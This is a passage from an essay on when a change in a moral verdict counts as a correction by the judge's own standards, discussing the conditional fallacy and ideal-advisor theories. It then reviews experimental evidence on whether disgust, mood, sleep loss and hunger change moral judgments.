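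The member may also reject the total because the explanation is too hard to follow. The economist Itzhak Gilboa, whom Dietrich and colleagues quote, calls a way of behaving rational for a person who doesn't wish to change it "when confronted with the analysis". By that test, a person too confused by the analysis to want a change is rational. This may have affected the experiments on gambles. In the laboratory study by Nielsen and Rehbeck, 90% of subjects accepted dominance, the most popular of the six rules, and 85% of those who accepted it broke it at least once. Even after seeing an explanation, people left about half of these conflicts unchanged. Bayle and colleagues suspect that people don't always recognize a violation of the more demanding rules when someone points it out. The limit that caused the error would then also stop people from seeing it, so if they didn't disown the choice,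 that would be poor evidence that they had a different standard.

Sometimes, though, the member's standard is to use only three features. A judge with a limited memory can reasonably adopt the rule "look at what matters most and ignore the rest". To find out whether the member uses the rule only because of limited memory, someone could offer to add in the other seven features accurately, without taking extra time, and make sure the member understands how. If the member accepts, the rule was only a way to cope with limited memory, and Ben should have come first. If the member replies that the other seven would only distract from what a kidney is for, Ana was rightly ahead by the member's standards, and the score sheet was wrong.

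## What it is for a judge to endorse a correction

Under an endorsement test, a change of verdict is a correction if the judge would accept it when rested, attentive, informed and consistent. This generalizes the question of whether the committee member would accept the full totals for Ana and Ben.

The test works for the patient whose age the member misread late in the evening. After a night's sleep and a second look at the page, the member would accept the change from 55 to 62. These improve the member's judgment without changing the case, since the patient is still 47. But judges also reach verdicts about their own situation, such as whether to decide now or wait. Then better conditions change the case as well as the judge, so the test can give the wrong answer.

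### From an ideal observer to a better-informed self

Defining good judgment by what someone would think under ideal conditions is an old idea. The philosopher Kawall notes that David Hume and Adam Smith have both been read as ideal observer theorists, and calls Roderick Firth's 1952 article perhaps the best-known explicit defence of such a theory. On Firth's view, an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. The observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them vividly, has no personal interests or passions at stake, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person.

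A test of faithfulness needs an observer who has the judge's own standards, so Firth's observer is the wrong one to use. An observer with no personal interests would refuse the member's brother his five extra points, and a member who sincerely believes that people may put their own family first would not accept that as a correction.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes a suitable idealization, though his subject is what is good for a person apart from morality. He imagines A+, a version of an actual person, A, who has full knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of imagination, and faultless reasoning about means and ends. A can learn something about his own good from what A+ wants. *On the limits of idealized values* explains that views like this are attractive because they allow what people value now to differ from what is valuable for them, so people can make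 mistakes. In one of its examples, Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy, but Doggo is a simple robot with no consciousness. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about Doggo's happiness. His standards need not change, since he can still care about every creature that can be happy.

### How the "if" changes the case

Definitions of this kind are prone to a mistake that the philosopher Robert Shope named the conditional fallacy in 1978. A definition that says what something is by what would happen under certain conditions goes wrong when those conditions would change the thing. Suikkanen's *Contractualism and the conditional fallacy* illustrates this with a shy chameleon that blushes red whenever anyone looks at it. Suppose we define a thing as red if it would look red to normal observers in good light. The chameleon is green when nobody is looking, but it would look red to observers,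 so the definition wrongly counts it as red even when it is unobserved.

Let p be the claim that a verdict is right by the judge's standards, q the claim that the judge is rested, attentive, informed and consistent, and r the claim that the judge accepts the verdict. The natural test is then

p if and only if: if q were true, r would be true.

The test can fail when p's truth value would be different if q were true. If p is true but would then be false, the improved judge would reject the verdict, and the test wrongly counts it as a mistake now. If p is false but would then be true, the improved judge would accept the verdict, and the test wrongly counts it as right now, just as the chameleon counts as red.

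Tiredness causes the first kind of failure. Suppose the member has until 8 a.m. to rank two patients and is still working at 2 a.m. After reading the same paragraph three times, the member thinks, "I ought to put this decision off until I've slept."

1. By the member's standards, nobody should settle a close case while too tired to follow the file, if the case can wait. This one can, so the verdict is right.
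2. The test tells us to imagine the member rested at 2 a.m.
3. The rested member can follow the file and has no reason to wait, so he or she would think, "I ought to decide now."
4. The test therefore counts the change from "put it off" to "decide now" as a correction.

If the exhausted member followed the test, he or she would rank the patients without understanding the files.

Ignorance works the same way. Suppose the file doesn't explain why a patient missed appointments, and the member thinks, "I ought to find out."

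1. By the member's standards the reason matters, and one phone call to the dialysis unit would settle it. The verdict is right.
2. The test tells us to imagine that the member already knows the reason.
3. The informed member would learn nothing from the call and would see no point in making it.
4. The test therefore counts "I ought to find out" as a mistake.

In *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, Robertson (2003) discusses a similar case, in which someone's ignorance is a reason to go to the library. David Sobel, whose work Robertson examines, calls such reasons fragile because the person has them but the ideally informed version of the person does not.

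The test can also fail in the opposite way. Suppose the hospital removes names from the files so that members can't favour people they know, and the member unknowingly scores a neighbour. By the member's standards, anyone who recognizes a patient should step aside and anyone who doesn't should carry on. A fully informed member would know whose file it was and would think, "I ought to step aside." The test implies that the actual member ought to step aside too, even though it is fair for them to continue because they don't know whose file it is.

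Asking for less improvement helps with some of these cases. Bernard Williams held that people have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation from their existing motives could lead them to do it. Robertson points out that such deliberation requires only the relevant facts. People can know that they lack a fact, and this can move them to look it up. Similarly, the member at 2 a.m. may be alert enough to work out that tired people should wait.

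But Robertson also describes Emma, whose brain makes her unable to deliberate soundly about anything. A pill would cure her, but it causes extreme and eternal pain in anyone who can deliberate soundly even once. Emma seems to have an excellent reason to take it, yet no version of her that deliberated soundly would want to. A member too exhausted to notice their exhaustion is in a similar but less extreme position.

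### Advice from the improved self

Railton asks what A+ "would want his non-idealized self A to want" if he were in A's actual circumstances, rather than what A+ wants for himself. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) presents this wording as an attempt to escape the fallacy. The philosopher Michael Smith takes the same approach, using an example adapted from Gary Watson. A squash player has just lost badly and is so angry that she would hit her opponent in the face with the racquet if she went over to shake hands. A fully rational version of the player would go over and shake hands, but she would advise the actual player to leave the court and calm down.

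The same approach handles the committee's cases. The rested self knows how tired the actual member is and advises waiting until morning. The self who knows the patient is a neighbour also knows that the actual member doesn't, and sees nothing wrong with the member continuing. Emma's improved self can tell her to take the pill.

"I ought to find out" is a harder case. An adviser who knows that the patient missed appointments because of a stay in another hospital could just want the member to raise the score, without recommending a phone call. Robertson suggests in a footnote that the adviser may need to know only that the person lacks some information, and may lack it too. Such an adviser would recommend the call. Tubert (2016) offers another solution in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, arguing that advisers must take into account what people are able to do. The member could write down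 a higher score by luck, but can't raise it on the basis of a hospital stay they don't know about.

Robert Johnson objected in 1997 that the advice model connects reasons to advice rather than to motivation, since the improved self can want the actual self to do something without either of them wanting to do it. The rested member has no wish to wait, and the exhausted one may insist on finishing. So it is a little odd to say that the judge endorses waiting, when neither version would say "I ought to wait." Tubert replies that an adviser works from the actual person's basic desires and abilities, so good advice is advice the person could act on. "Could" has to be read broadly here. The exhausted member may be in no state to listen, but it is possible for someone in those circumstances to notice the blurred page and stop.

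An adviser also has to know which features of the actual person to take as given. Tubert divides desires into those that depend on other desires and those that don't. Wanting to take the number 5 bus depends on wanting to go to the beach and believing that the bus goes there, so an adviser can criticize it if the belief is false. Wanting to be at the beach may not depend on any other desire, and if so, the adviser has to accept it as part of the circumstances. This rule is sensible for advice about a trip to the beach, but it suits moral verdicts less well. A foul mood can make the member want to see smokers lose, and this wish may not depend on any other desire either. Under Tubert's rule the adviser should then accept it, but an endorsement test is supposed to remove it.

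Another puzzle is why the improved self should care what the actual self does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) credits this puzzle to Matthew Bedke and considers it important. It matters less for judges, because the improved self can give a verdict without wanting anything. The committee member presumably has views about what any exhausted colleague should do at 2 a.m., and the improved self only has to apply them to the actual member. But then the improved self adds only accuracy, because the member's standards and exhaustion together already support waiting.

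The adviser should not speak to the member either. Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, criticizes Kate Manne's version of the advice model, on which people have a reason to do something only if they would be motivated to do it after an ideal adviser had reasoned with them. Hyun imagines Ms. Introvert, who is lonely and has good reason to call an old friend, but needs weeks to recover from any conversation. After talking with the adviser, she would not want to call the friend at all. Manne suggests considering shorter conversations. This helps a man who thinks that his glass of petrol is gin, because the adviser can tell him to check the glass without telling him what is in it. It doesn't help Ms. Introvert, since Hyun can stipulate that even the shortest conversation exhausts her.

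A judge can also be a group, which raises further problems. Suikkanen examines Nicholas Southwood's theory, on which an act is wrong if perfectly rational deliberators would agree to live by a code that forbids it. Such people would never settle a disagreement by coercion, so they would not need a rule against it, and the theory would not make coercion wrong for the rest of us. Southwood saw that having the ideal group advise the actual one doesn't solve this, because nobody can agree on other people's behalf about how those people will live. The ideal group could agree on how its own members would live in our circumstances, but a code that requires the right amount of charity where few people give will require the wrong amount where everyone does.

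A hospital committee whose standards are whatever its members have agreed on faces a version of this problem. An ideal committee needs no rule about members who come to meetings without reading the files, because its members always read them. It can recommend such a rule to the actual committee, but the recommendation alone doesn't make the rule a standard, because it isn't an agreement.

### Limiting the test, or waiting

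Crispin Wright's repair is to put the ideal conditions at the front of the claim. In Suikkanen's account, Wright replaces "X is F if and only if X would be G in conditions C" with a "provisional equation": if conditions C obtain, then X would be F if and only if X would be G. Applied to judges, this becomes:

If a judge is rested, attentive, informed and consistent, then a verdict is right by the judge's standards if and only if the judge would accept it.

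Since the member at 2 a.m. isn't rested, this no longer implies that "put it off" is a mistake, but it doesn't imply that the verdict is right either. It implies nothing about tired or ignorant judges, who are most likely to need correcting.

The equation can fail even when the conditions hold, because accepting a verdict may change whether it is true. Suppose a rested, informed member has a grudge against a patient and knows it. By the member's standards, anyone with a grudge should step aside. But this member is so honest that accepting the verdict "I ought to step aside" would end the grudge at once. If asked, the member would either accept the verdict and thereby make it false, or foresee this and decline it, even though it was true when the question was asked. The example is artificial, but so is the shy chameleon, and a definition should cover both. *Response-dependence and Conditional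 Fallacy Problems* compares Wright's repair with two others, Mark Johnston's use of dispositions and Blackburn's "elasticity" approach.

A simpler way to avoid the "if" is to ask the next day. The member who went to bed at 2 a.m. can then say, "I was right to stop." Sleeping has not changed how tired the member was the night before, so the answer is about the original situation.

But a change can be a correction even if the judge never actually accepts it, because a misread age is a mistake even if nobody notices. Actual acceptance is also unreliable when the review goes badly. A member who has learned that the patient did badly after the transplant may think the low score was wise, even though it came from misreading the age. People also tire during reviews, and the experiments on gambles suggest that what they keep can depend on the order in which they meet the arguments. The member's standards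 may also have changed by the time anyone asks.

### When the change produces its own approval

Suppose the hospital's new director believes kidneys should go to people with jobs, and sends the member on a month's retreat. The member sleeps eight hours a night and attends excellent lectures on transplant medicine. In long group sessions, the leaders praise every opinion that agrees with the director's and humiliate anyone who disagrees. The member comes home rested, attentive and well informed. The member is also more consistent, having lost every concern that conflicted with the director's view. When shown the old scores, the member calls them mistakes and is grateful for the retreat.

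This brainwashing was a correction by the natural test. The change is self-certifying because the process that puts the judge in better conditions also rewrites the standards the judge uses to assess the result. This problem differs from the conditional fallacy, in which the better conditions alter the case. Here the case stays the same, but the judge assesses it by different standards. The advice model doesn't prevent this, since the member who came back from the retreat would advise their earlier self to go.

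Self-certifying change can happen without a malicious actor. Railton's A+ has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his environment, and nobody knows what acquiring so much knowledge would do to a person. A committee member who learned in detail how every patient on the waiting list was suffering might become more compassionate or go numb. Either way, the member might consider their earlier scores naive.

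Suikkanen describes another repair for conditional definitions, from David Lewis, that suggests a partial remedy. Lewis ties such definitions to particular times and stipulates that the underlying basis of the property stays the same while the conditions change. For a judge, the basis is the standards. We can stipulate that the member keeps the standards he or she had when first scoring the file, and that only the member's alertness, information and consistency improve. The member back from the retreat then has no authority over the old scores. But people can become consistent by dropping whichever concern is in the way, and this counts as keeping the standards only if the rest of the standards favour dropping it.

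### Before, after, or both

Requiring the judge's approval before the change is no better on its own. It might exclude the retreat, since the member would have refused to go if someone had described the group sessions in advance. But people often can't know in advance what a correction will involve, and a judge who needs correcting may be unable to recognize the need.

| What happens to the member | Approves before | Approves after | Original standards support the new verdicts |
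|---|---|---|---|
| Rereads the file and corrects the age | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refuses to reread because of tiredness, but a colleague insists | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adopts a score sheet that leaves out how factors affect one another | Yes | No | No |
| Goes on the director's retreat | No | Yes | No |
| Takes a pill that dulls pity, in order to sleep better | Yes | Yes | No |

A rule based only on when the member approves cannot distinguish the change brought about by the colleague who insists on a second reading from the one brought about by the director who organizes the retreat. Both changes count as corrections if approval afterwards is enough, and neither does if the member must also approve beforehand.

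The pill passes even when the test requires approval both before and after taking it. Refusing patients keeps the member awake at night, and the pill lets the member sleep. It also leads the member to score patients with young children lower, and the member no longer minds doing so. Beforehand, the member approved of sleeping better, not of the lower scores. The test should therefore require approval of the verdicts rather than of the treatment that leads to them. If someone had asked before the first pill whether a given patient with young children should lose points, the member would have said no.

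A judge can go astray in small steps even while approving each verdict before and after reaching it. Suppose employment counts for nothing at first, and at each of nine meetings the member agrees to add one point for it because a single point seems too small to argue about. The member approves each change both before and after making it. After the ninth meeting, employment is worth nine points, which the member would have rejected at the start. Gamester deliberately allows such changes in chains of outlooks, because the chains are meant to capture moral improvement in general. A test for corrections has to compare the final verdict with the standards the judge had at the beginning.

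### Endorsement as evidence

Each of these repairs works to the extent that it brings the test back to the judge's standards at the time of the original verdict. It is simpler to put those standards into the definition:

A change of verdict is a self-endorsed correction if the standards the judge held when giving the first verdict support the new verdict over the old one, once applied without mistakes to the facts of the case. If the verdict is about what the judge should do, those facts include the judge's tiredness and ignorance, and the standards can require only what a judge in that state could do for a good reason.

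On this wording, the member at 2 a.m. is right both to wait and to call the dialysis unit, and the member who unknowingly scores a neighbour is right to continue. The second reading is a correction even though the member refused it, but the retreat and the pill are not corrections. Shope, in *Rawls, Brandt, and the Definition of Rational Desires*, favours a similar strategy for defining rational desire. He finds Rawls's and Brandt's definitions unsatisfactory mainly because they contain counterfactual claims, and he looks for an approach without them.

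The judge's acceptance is then evidence that a change is a correction, but doesn't make it one. A biologist who wants to know the colour of a shy chameleon can use a hidden camera, and a good review of a judge's verdict should similarly disturb as little as possible. The member's acceptance is good evidence if the member is rested, attentive and informed, is answering about the original situation, and reached that state without any pressure on their standards. Refusal under the same conditions is equally good evidence against a correction. This kind of review requires someone to find out what the standards were, which can be hard, as it was with the evening penalty for smokers.

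Some cases remain undecided, such as when the member's standards don't favour any particular way of removing an inconsistency, or when Shannon refuses to believe a grim prognosis. In Shannon's case, the wording counts the lower score as a correction only if "applied to the facts" means the facts as they are, rather than as her own standards for belief let her see them. That reading suits someone who wants to know whether the score fits the patient, but someone has no obvious reason to adopt it if they think Shannon's standards for belief are as much hers as her standards for scoring patients.

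The hardest cases involve facts that a judge can learn only through an experience that also changes what the judge cares about. Sobel's example is a food with a taste so unusual that people are glad to have tried it once but never want it again. Robertson doubts that people have to taste it to learn this, since they could be told. A description of a year on dialysis may likewise give the member all the information that matters by their original standards. If it can't, and the member learns the rest only by falling ill, the new scores will reflect both a better understanding of dialysis and new concerns, and the member may be unable to say how much of the change is due to each.

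## How far mood, disgust and fatigue move moral judgments

The committee member's nine-point drop between morning and evening was only an illustration. To find out how far such influences move real verdicts, psychologists have had people smell foul odours, drink bitters, watch comedy or stay awake for two nights before asking them what is right or wrong. Hardly anyone would stand by a verdict they gave only because the room smelled. If a smell makes a judge harsher on a shoplifter, the judge has made a performance error by almost any standards. (Disgust at the act itself is another matter, because some people treat it as a sign that the act is wrong.)

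Psychologists call a feeling incidental when its cause has nothing to do with the case being judged. On one account, described in *Scents of right and wrong*, a study of odours and moral judgment, incidental feelings could affect moral judgments because people mistake them for reactions to whatever they are judging, especially if they haven't noticed where the feelings came from. Most of the experiments use disgust. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) explains that disgust gives a cleaner test than anger of what a feeling does by itself, because anger usually includes the thought that somebody has done wrong, whereas rotting meat disgusts people even when nobody has.

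### Hypnosis, smells and dirty desks

The first published experiment of this kind used hypnosis. Wheatley and Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, recruited people who were easy to hypnotize and suggested to them that they would feel a pang of disgust when they read an ordinary word, either "take" or "often". The participants then read short stories, half of which contained the word, and rated the same behaviour as more immoral when the word was there. One story contained no wrongdoing. Its main character, Dan, picks discussion topics that will interest both students and professors. According to *The (Un)reliability of Moral Judgments*, about a third of those who felt disgust while reading about Dan condemned him, and one explained that "it just seems like he's up to something".

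In 2008 Simone Schnall, Haidt and two colleagues published four experiments that induced disgust without hypnosis. In one, people who smelled a novelty "fart spray" rated various offences as more wrong than people who smelled nothing. In the other three, participants worked at a filthy desk, wrote about a disgusting memory, or watched a man dig through a foul toilet in the film *Trainspotting*, and only those who pay close attention to their own bodily sensations became harsher. Subgroup results like these need repeating, because researchers who can look at several subgroups are more likely to find an effect in one by chance.

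Several attempts to repeat or extend these findings failed. Landy and Goodwin describe a team that trained people to feel disgust at the word "part" and found that they judged stories containing it no more harshly. Another team tried the spray and found no effect. Schnall and two co-authors had also reported that people who washed their hands after the toilet scene judged less harshly, but a replication with a 99% chance of detecting that effect found no difference. One objection to the replication was that many ratings were already near the top of the scale, which left little room for disgust to raise them. In almost all the failed studies, though, participants reported feeling disgusted, so weak stimuli don't explain the failures.

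Schnall's team also got a null result in a pilot study in which participants put their arms into a gooey substance. The team suggested that participants discounted their disgust because the goo was so obviously its source. That would fit the theory about unnoticed sources, but a bitter drink is just as obvious a source, and it later produced one of the largest effects on record.

Disgust has even seemed to make people more permissive. In *Moral judgment modulation by disgust is bi-directionally moderated by individual sensitivity*, Ong, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues (2014) flashed disgusted or neutral faces at 51 students in Singapore, too briefly for them to notice, before asking whether it was acceptable to harm one person for the greater good. The students accepted the harm in 56% of cases after disgusted faces and 50% after neutral ones. Among the 28 who also filled in a questionnaire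 on disgust, those who were easily disgusted became more accepting of the harm after disgusted faces, while the others tended to become less accepting. When 26 other students could see the faces, the average difference disappeared, but the link with sensitivity remained. However, the students' own reports of disgust rose equally after both kinds of face, so it is unclear whether disgust changed their answers.

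### Fifty experiments together

Landy and Goodwin collected every experiment they could find, published or not, on whether disgust makes moral judgments harsher. They expressed each result as d, the difference between the disgusted and control groups' average ratings divided by the typical spread of ratings within a group. At a d of 0, a randomly chosen disgusted person is harsher than a randomly chosen control 50% of the time, and at a d of 1, about 76% of the time. Across 50 experiments, the average d was 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.19), which corresponds to 53%.

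That small average depends on which studies were published. Among the published experiments, small studies tended to report large effects, as we would expect if small studies that found little or no effect had gone unpublished. When Landy and Goodwin applied a standard correction that estimates how many studies are missing and fills them in, it added ten studies and the effect disappeared.

| Studies combined | Average effect of disgust |
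|---|---|
| Landy and Goodwin: all 50 experiments | 0.11 |
| The 31 published ones | 0.17 |
| The 19 unpublished ones | 0.03 |
| The published ones, after filling in missing studies | −0.01 |
| Salvo and colleagues: 61 published studies of passing disgust | 0.30 |

The correction can lower the estimate too much if small studies found larger effects for some other reason, such as stronger stimuli. But Landy and Goodwin also have a reason to think that even 0.11 is too high. Someone made to work at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter, and someone who watches the toilet scene may disapprove of the drug addict in it. Either reaction could carry over to their judgment of the next offender, even if disgust itself had no effect.

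Disgust had a slightly larger effect on judgments of stories like Dan's, which involve no wrongdoing. In 13 experiments, it made people rate innocent acts as a little worse, with an average d of 0.21. Landy and Goodwin treat this result as preliminary, and the effect was again weaker in unpublished studies (0.14) than in published ones (0.33).

Schnall's team, which ran the 2008 experiments, replied in *Landy and Goodwin (2015) Confirmed Most of Our Findings Then Drew the Wrong Conclusions*. Landy and Goodwin defended themselves in *Our Conclusions Were Tentative, But Appropriate*. The uncorrected average is above zero, which supports Schnall's team. Landy and Goodwin also had too few studies to test whether disgust affects only certain people, such as those attentive to their bodies. Johnson, Wortman and colleagues tested that idea directly in *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments*,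 with 1,412 participants in two studies. They found no overall effect of disgust, and no sign that attention to bodily states or awareness of one's mood made a difference.

The most recent review, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), combined 101 studies and found a larger average effect of 0.40, on nearly the same scale as d. Almost half of those studies were correlational, and many of the rest measured something other than verdicts on cases, such as political attitudes. The effect was 0.30 for passing disgust alone and 0.05 for dirty surroundings, like the filthy desk. The review covered only peer-reviewed publications up to October 2021, so it excluded unpublished studies, in which Landy and Goodwin found no effect. It also omitted the two large studies by Johnson's team and the largest test of bitter drinks. Its tests found no sign of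 publication bias, but they check for a lopsided pattern in the published results and can't replace the missing ones. Landy and Goodwin's lower figure is therefore more credible.

### Bitter drinks and ice water

Taste and smell were the most promising evidence left for the theory, because they had larger effects in Landy and Goodwin's analysis than pictures or memories did. In 2011 Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, fruit punch or water, and asked them to rate six of Wheatley and Haidt's stories, including ones about a man who eats his dead dog and a politician who takes bribes. People who had the bitter drink judged much more harshly than those who had water (d = 1.09) or punch (d = 1.22), and the effect looked largest among the 19 conservatives.

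*Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, 2020) reported eleven repetitions of the experiment in the United States and Europe, with 1,137 participants. The bitters disgusted people as intended, scoring 5.8 for disgustingness on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.0 for the punch and 1.4 for the water. Moral ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, hardly differed across the three drinks.

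| Drink | Average wrongness rating |
|---|---|
| Bitters | 70.7 |
| Water | 68.9 |
| Fruit punch | 71.3 |

In one analysis of the individual ratings, participants who drank the bitter drink judged more harshly than those who drank water. But the punch group was at least as harsh as the bitter group, so disgust is a poor explanation for the difference. Ghelfi and colleagues also ruled out a difference of 0.3 or more between the bitter group and either of the others. Among 142 conservatives the estimates were less precise, but the punch group was again the harshest. FORRT's *A Bad Taste in the Mouth*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the Ghelfi study as the only replication of the 2011 study and records it as a failure.

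Perhaps any unpleasant feeling, not just disgust, makes people judge more harshly. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, had 77 students put a gloved hand into one of three containers while they rated offences. One held lukewarm water, one held ice water, and one held a mixture of canned soup, black beans and fried gluten that the experimenters said was vomit. For moderate offences, such as lying to a good friend, the average rating on a scale from 0 to 7 was 3.4 with lukewarm water, 3.6 with the "vomit" and 4.1 with ice water. Only the ice-water ratings differed reliably from the lukewarm-water ratings. The ratings of murder and of a walk in the park barely changed, perhaps because they were already at the ends of the scale.

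The ice-water effect is large (d of about 0.7), but each group had only roughly 25 people. Ice water also caused more discomfort than the soup caused disgust, so the experiment may have compared a strong feeling with a weaker one. In a second study, Olatunji and colleagues found that students with a hand in the soup recommended harsher punishment for offences against purity than for other offences, while ice water had the opposite effect. Landy and Goodwin had found no such difference across the whole literature. These two studies can't establish how much discomfort matters, but it deserves a larger study.

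Disgust may still play a part in moral judgment without causing slips. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined data from 72,443 people and found that those who are more easily disgusted in general also condemn more, with a correlation of 0.23. Landy and Goodwin's 0.11 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. A lasting trait makes people judge differently from one another without making them depart from their own standards, which it may have helped to form. Disgust may also affect judgments of people more than judgments of acts. Laurent and Li (2024), in *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral*, described a man who snacks on either chips or dead skin from his feet and then commits an offence such as shoplifting. Participants thought the skin-eater was a worse person but didn't rate his offence as significantly worse.

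### A comedy clip before the footbridge

The best-known study of mood and moral judgment is *Manipulations of Emotional Context Shape Moral Judgment* (2006), by the psychologists Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno. They showed 79 people five minutes of either *Saturday Night Live* or a documentary about a Spanish village, then asked about two trolley cases. Of the 41 who had watched the comedy, 10 approved of pushing a stranger off a footbridge, compared with 3 of the 38 who had watched the documentary. The clip made no difference to judgments about diverting the trolley with a switch. Valdesolo and DeSteno suggested that most people reject the push because the thought of it is so unpleasant, and that cheerfulness offsets some of that feeling.

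The difference between the groups is about seven people, so the true effect could be much smaller. Later experiments have supported part of the idea. Strohminger, Lewis and Meyer (2011), in *Divergent Effects of Different Positive Emotions on Moral Judgment*, found that amusement made people more willing to accept such acts, while elevation, the uplifting feeling of seeing someone do good, made them less willing. A good mood in general therefore can't be the cause. Gawronski and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Incidental Emotions on Moral Dilemma Judgments*, ran six experiments with 727 people and varied the dilemmas to separate concern for consequences from concern for moral rules. Happy participants gave less weight to the rules but the same weight to consequences. Sadness and anger had no significant effect.

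The evidence for this effect is stronger than the evidence for disgust, because separate groups using different methods found that amusement or happiness shifted judgments in the same direction. But these studies varied the original experiment rather than repeating it exactly, and nearly all the evidence concerns hypothetical sacrifices. A cheerful committee member might be more willing to bend a rule about missed appointments, but no one can infer that from responses to the footbridge dilemma.

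### Two nights without sleep

Killgore and colleagues (2007), in *The Effects of 53 Hours of Sleep Deprivation on Moral Judgment*, tested 26 healthy adults when rested and again after two nights awake. After sleep deprivation, participants took longer over dilemmas that involved harming someone directly, but not over other dilemmas. Those who had scored high on a test of emotional intelligence changed less in their willingness to accept solutions that went against their moral beliefs. The effect on speed was the clearest result, because the finding about verdicts depended on dividing a small sample by emotional intelligence.

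One night without sleep seems to affect moral judgments less. In *The Impact of One Night of Sleep Deprivation on Moral Judgments*, Tempesta and colleagues (2012) compared 48 people, some of whom had stayed up all night while the others had slept at home. Both groups judged the dilemmas in the same way. The sleepless group answered somewhat faster on the less emotional dilemmas, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that tiredness simply slows moral decisions.

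### Hungry judges and sleepy Mondays

Evidence from courts would be more persuasive, since the verdicts are real. The most famous study, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso's *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on parole requests. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. After a food break, the rate returned to about 65%. Danziger and his co-authors suggested that making many decisions in a row wears judges down, so they choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is.

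The inference depends on strong and weak cases being equally likely to come up early or late. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked Factors in the Analysis of Parole Decisions*, interviewed people involved in the hearings and found that this wasn't so. The boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Danziger and his co-authors replied that the pattern persisted after they allowed for legal representation. Hearing unrepresented prisoners last also can't explain the whole fall of 65 percentage points, because even a session that began with only represented prisoners and ended with only unrepresented ones would produce a fall of 20 points.

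The length of the hearings may also explain part of the effect. Glöckner (2016), in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited*, points out that favourable rulings took about seven minutes on average and refusals about five. Suppose six minutes remain before lunch and the judge can tell from the file roughly how long the next case will take. A sensible judge starts it if it looks like a quick refusal and leaves it until after lunch if it looks like a grant. The last ruling before the break will then nearly always be a refusal, even if hunger has no effect. Glöckner simulated judges who planned ahead like this and found a decline in favourable rulings similar in size to the real one. Hunger may still have affected the Israeli judges, but we can't tell from their rulings how much.

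A study of other courts looked at judges who had actually gone without food. In *Ramadan Fasting Increases Leniency in Judges from Pakistan and India*, Mehmood, Seror and Chen (2023) analyzed about half a million cases and found that Muslim judges acquitted more defendants when the daily fast was longer, and that higher courts reversed fewer of their decisions. Ramadan is also a time of prayer and reflection on mercy, so hunger may not be the cause. Still, the result makes it hard to claim that hungry judges are generally harsh.

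The claim that sleepy judges punish more harshly has held up less well. In *Sleepy Punishers Are Harsh Punishers* (2017), Cho, Barnes and Guanara reported that US federal judges gave sentences about 5% longer on the Monday after clocks go forward, when people have lost some sleep. Holger Spamann reanalysed the data in *Are Sleepy Punishers Really Harsh Punishers?* (2018) and found that the result depended on how the first study had transformed the sentences and which cases it had left out. With better methods, the effect for 1992 to 2003 was no longer significant. On another measure of harshness, the effect was in the opposite direction, and from 2004 to 2016 sentences were on average shorter on those Mondays.

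Andersson and colleagues (2025) also found evidence against the idea that people decide worse as a shift goes on. In *No Evidence for Decision Fatigue Using Large-Scale Field Data from Healthcare*, they registered their predictions in advance and used records of nurses who give medical advice by phone in Sweden. The data favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Deciding how urgently a caller needs care is closer to a transplant committee's work than the footbridge dilemma is, though it isn't quite a moral verdict.

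### How many verdicts would change

Suppose many judges score the same act, their scores follow a bell curve, and half of them condemn it in a room with clean air. If a smell makes every judge harsher by d, the number who condemn it rises as follows.

| Size of effect | Judges out of 100 who condemn the act |
|---|---|
| No effect | 50 |
| 0.11 (Landy and Goodwin, before correction) | 54 |
| 0.30 (Salvo and colleagues, passing disgust) | 62 |
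| 1.09 (the 2011 bitter drink, compared with water) | 86 |

The effect in the last row would make incidental disgust a major cause of moral error, but it did not replicate when eleven groups of researchers repeated the experiment. On the more credible estimate, disgust changes at most about four verdicts in 100, and fewer if most judges already agree about the act. The people Boerstler and her colleagues studied changed 10 to 18% of their answers about controversial pairs of kidney patients without being exposed to a foul smell or drink. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the kind of disgust that experimenters induce is unlikely to explain most of that inconsistency.

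An average effect near zero could result from large effects in opposite directions. If bitters made some people much harsher and others much more lenient, the average ratings would match, but the bitter drinkers' ratings would be more spread out than the water drinkers'. The figures from Ghelfi and colleagues show little sign of this. In six of their eleven studies, the bitter drinkers' ratings were less spread out. Most of the groups were small, so the studies could have missed a modest effect of this kind.

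These results support the prediction by Dwyer and her colleagues that context has little effect on moral judgments, at least where the context is a smell or a taste. They don't show that emotion has little effect, because the experiments didn't vary participants' feelings about the offences themselves, which Landy and Goodwin note may have mattered a great deal. Laboratory experiments also can't reproduce a bad month, grief or years of overwork, any of which might affect a person's moral judgments more than a bitter drink does.

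Amusement probably makes people somewhat more willing to accept a harmful act for the sake of a greater good, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Neither the effect of hunger on court rulings nor the effect of ordinary tiredness on moral verdicts is established. The claim that passing moods and bodily states are a main source of moral error therefore goes well beyond the evidence. Performance errors may still be common for other reasons. If a hospital moved its committee meetings from the evening to the morning, it might prevent a few errors such as misreading an age, but most of its members' inconsistency would probably remain.

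## Order effects and changes of verdict from week to week

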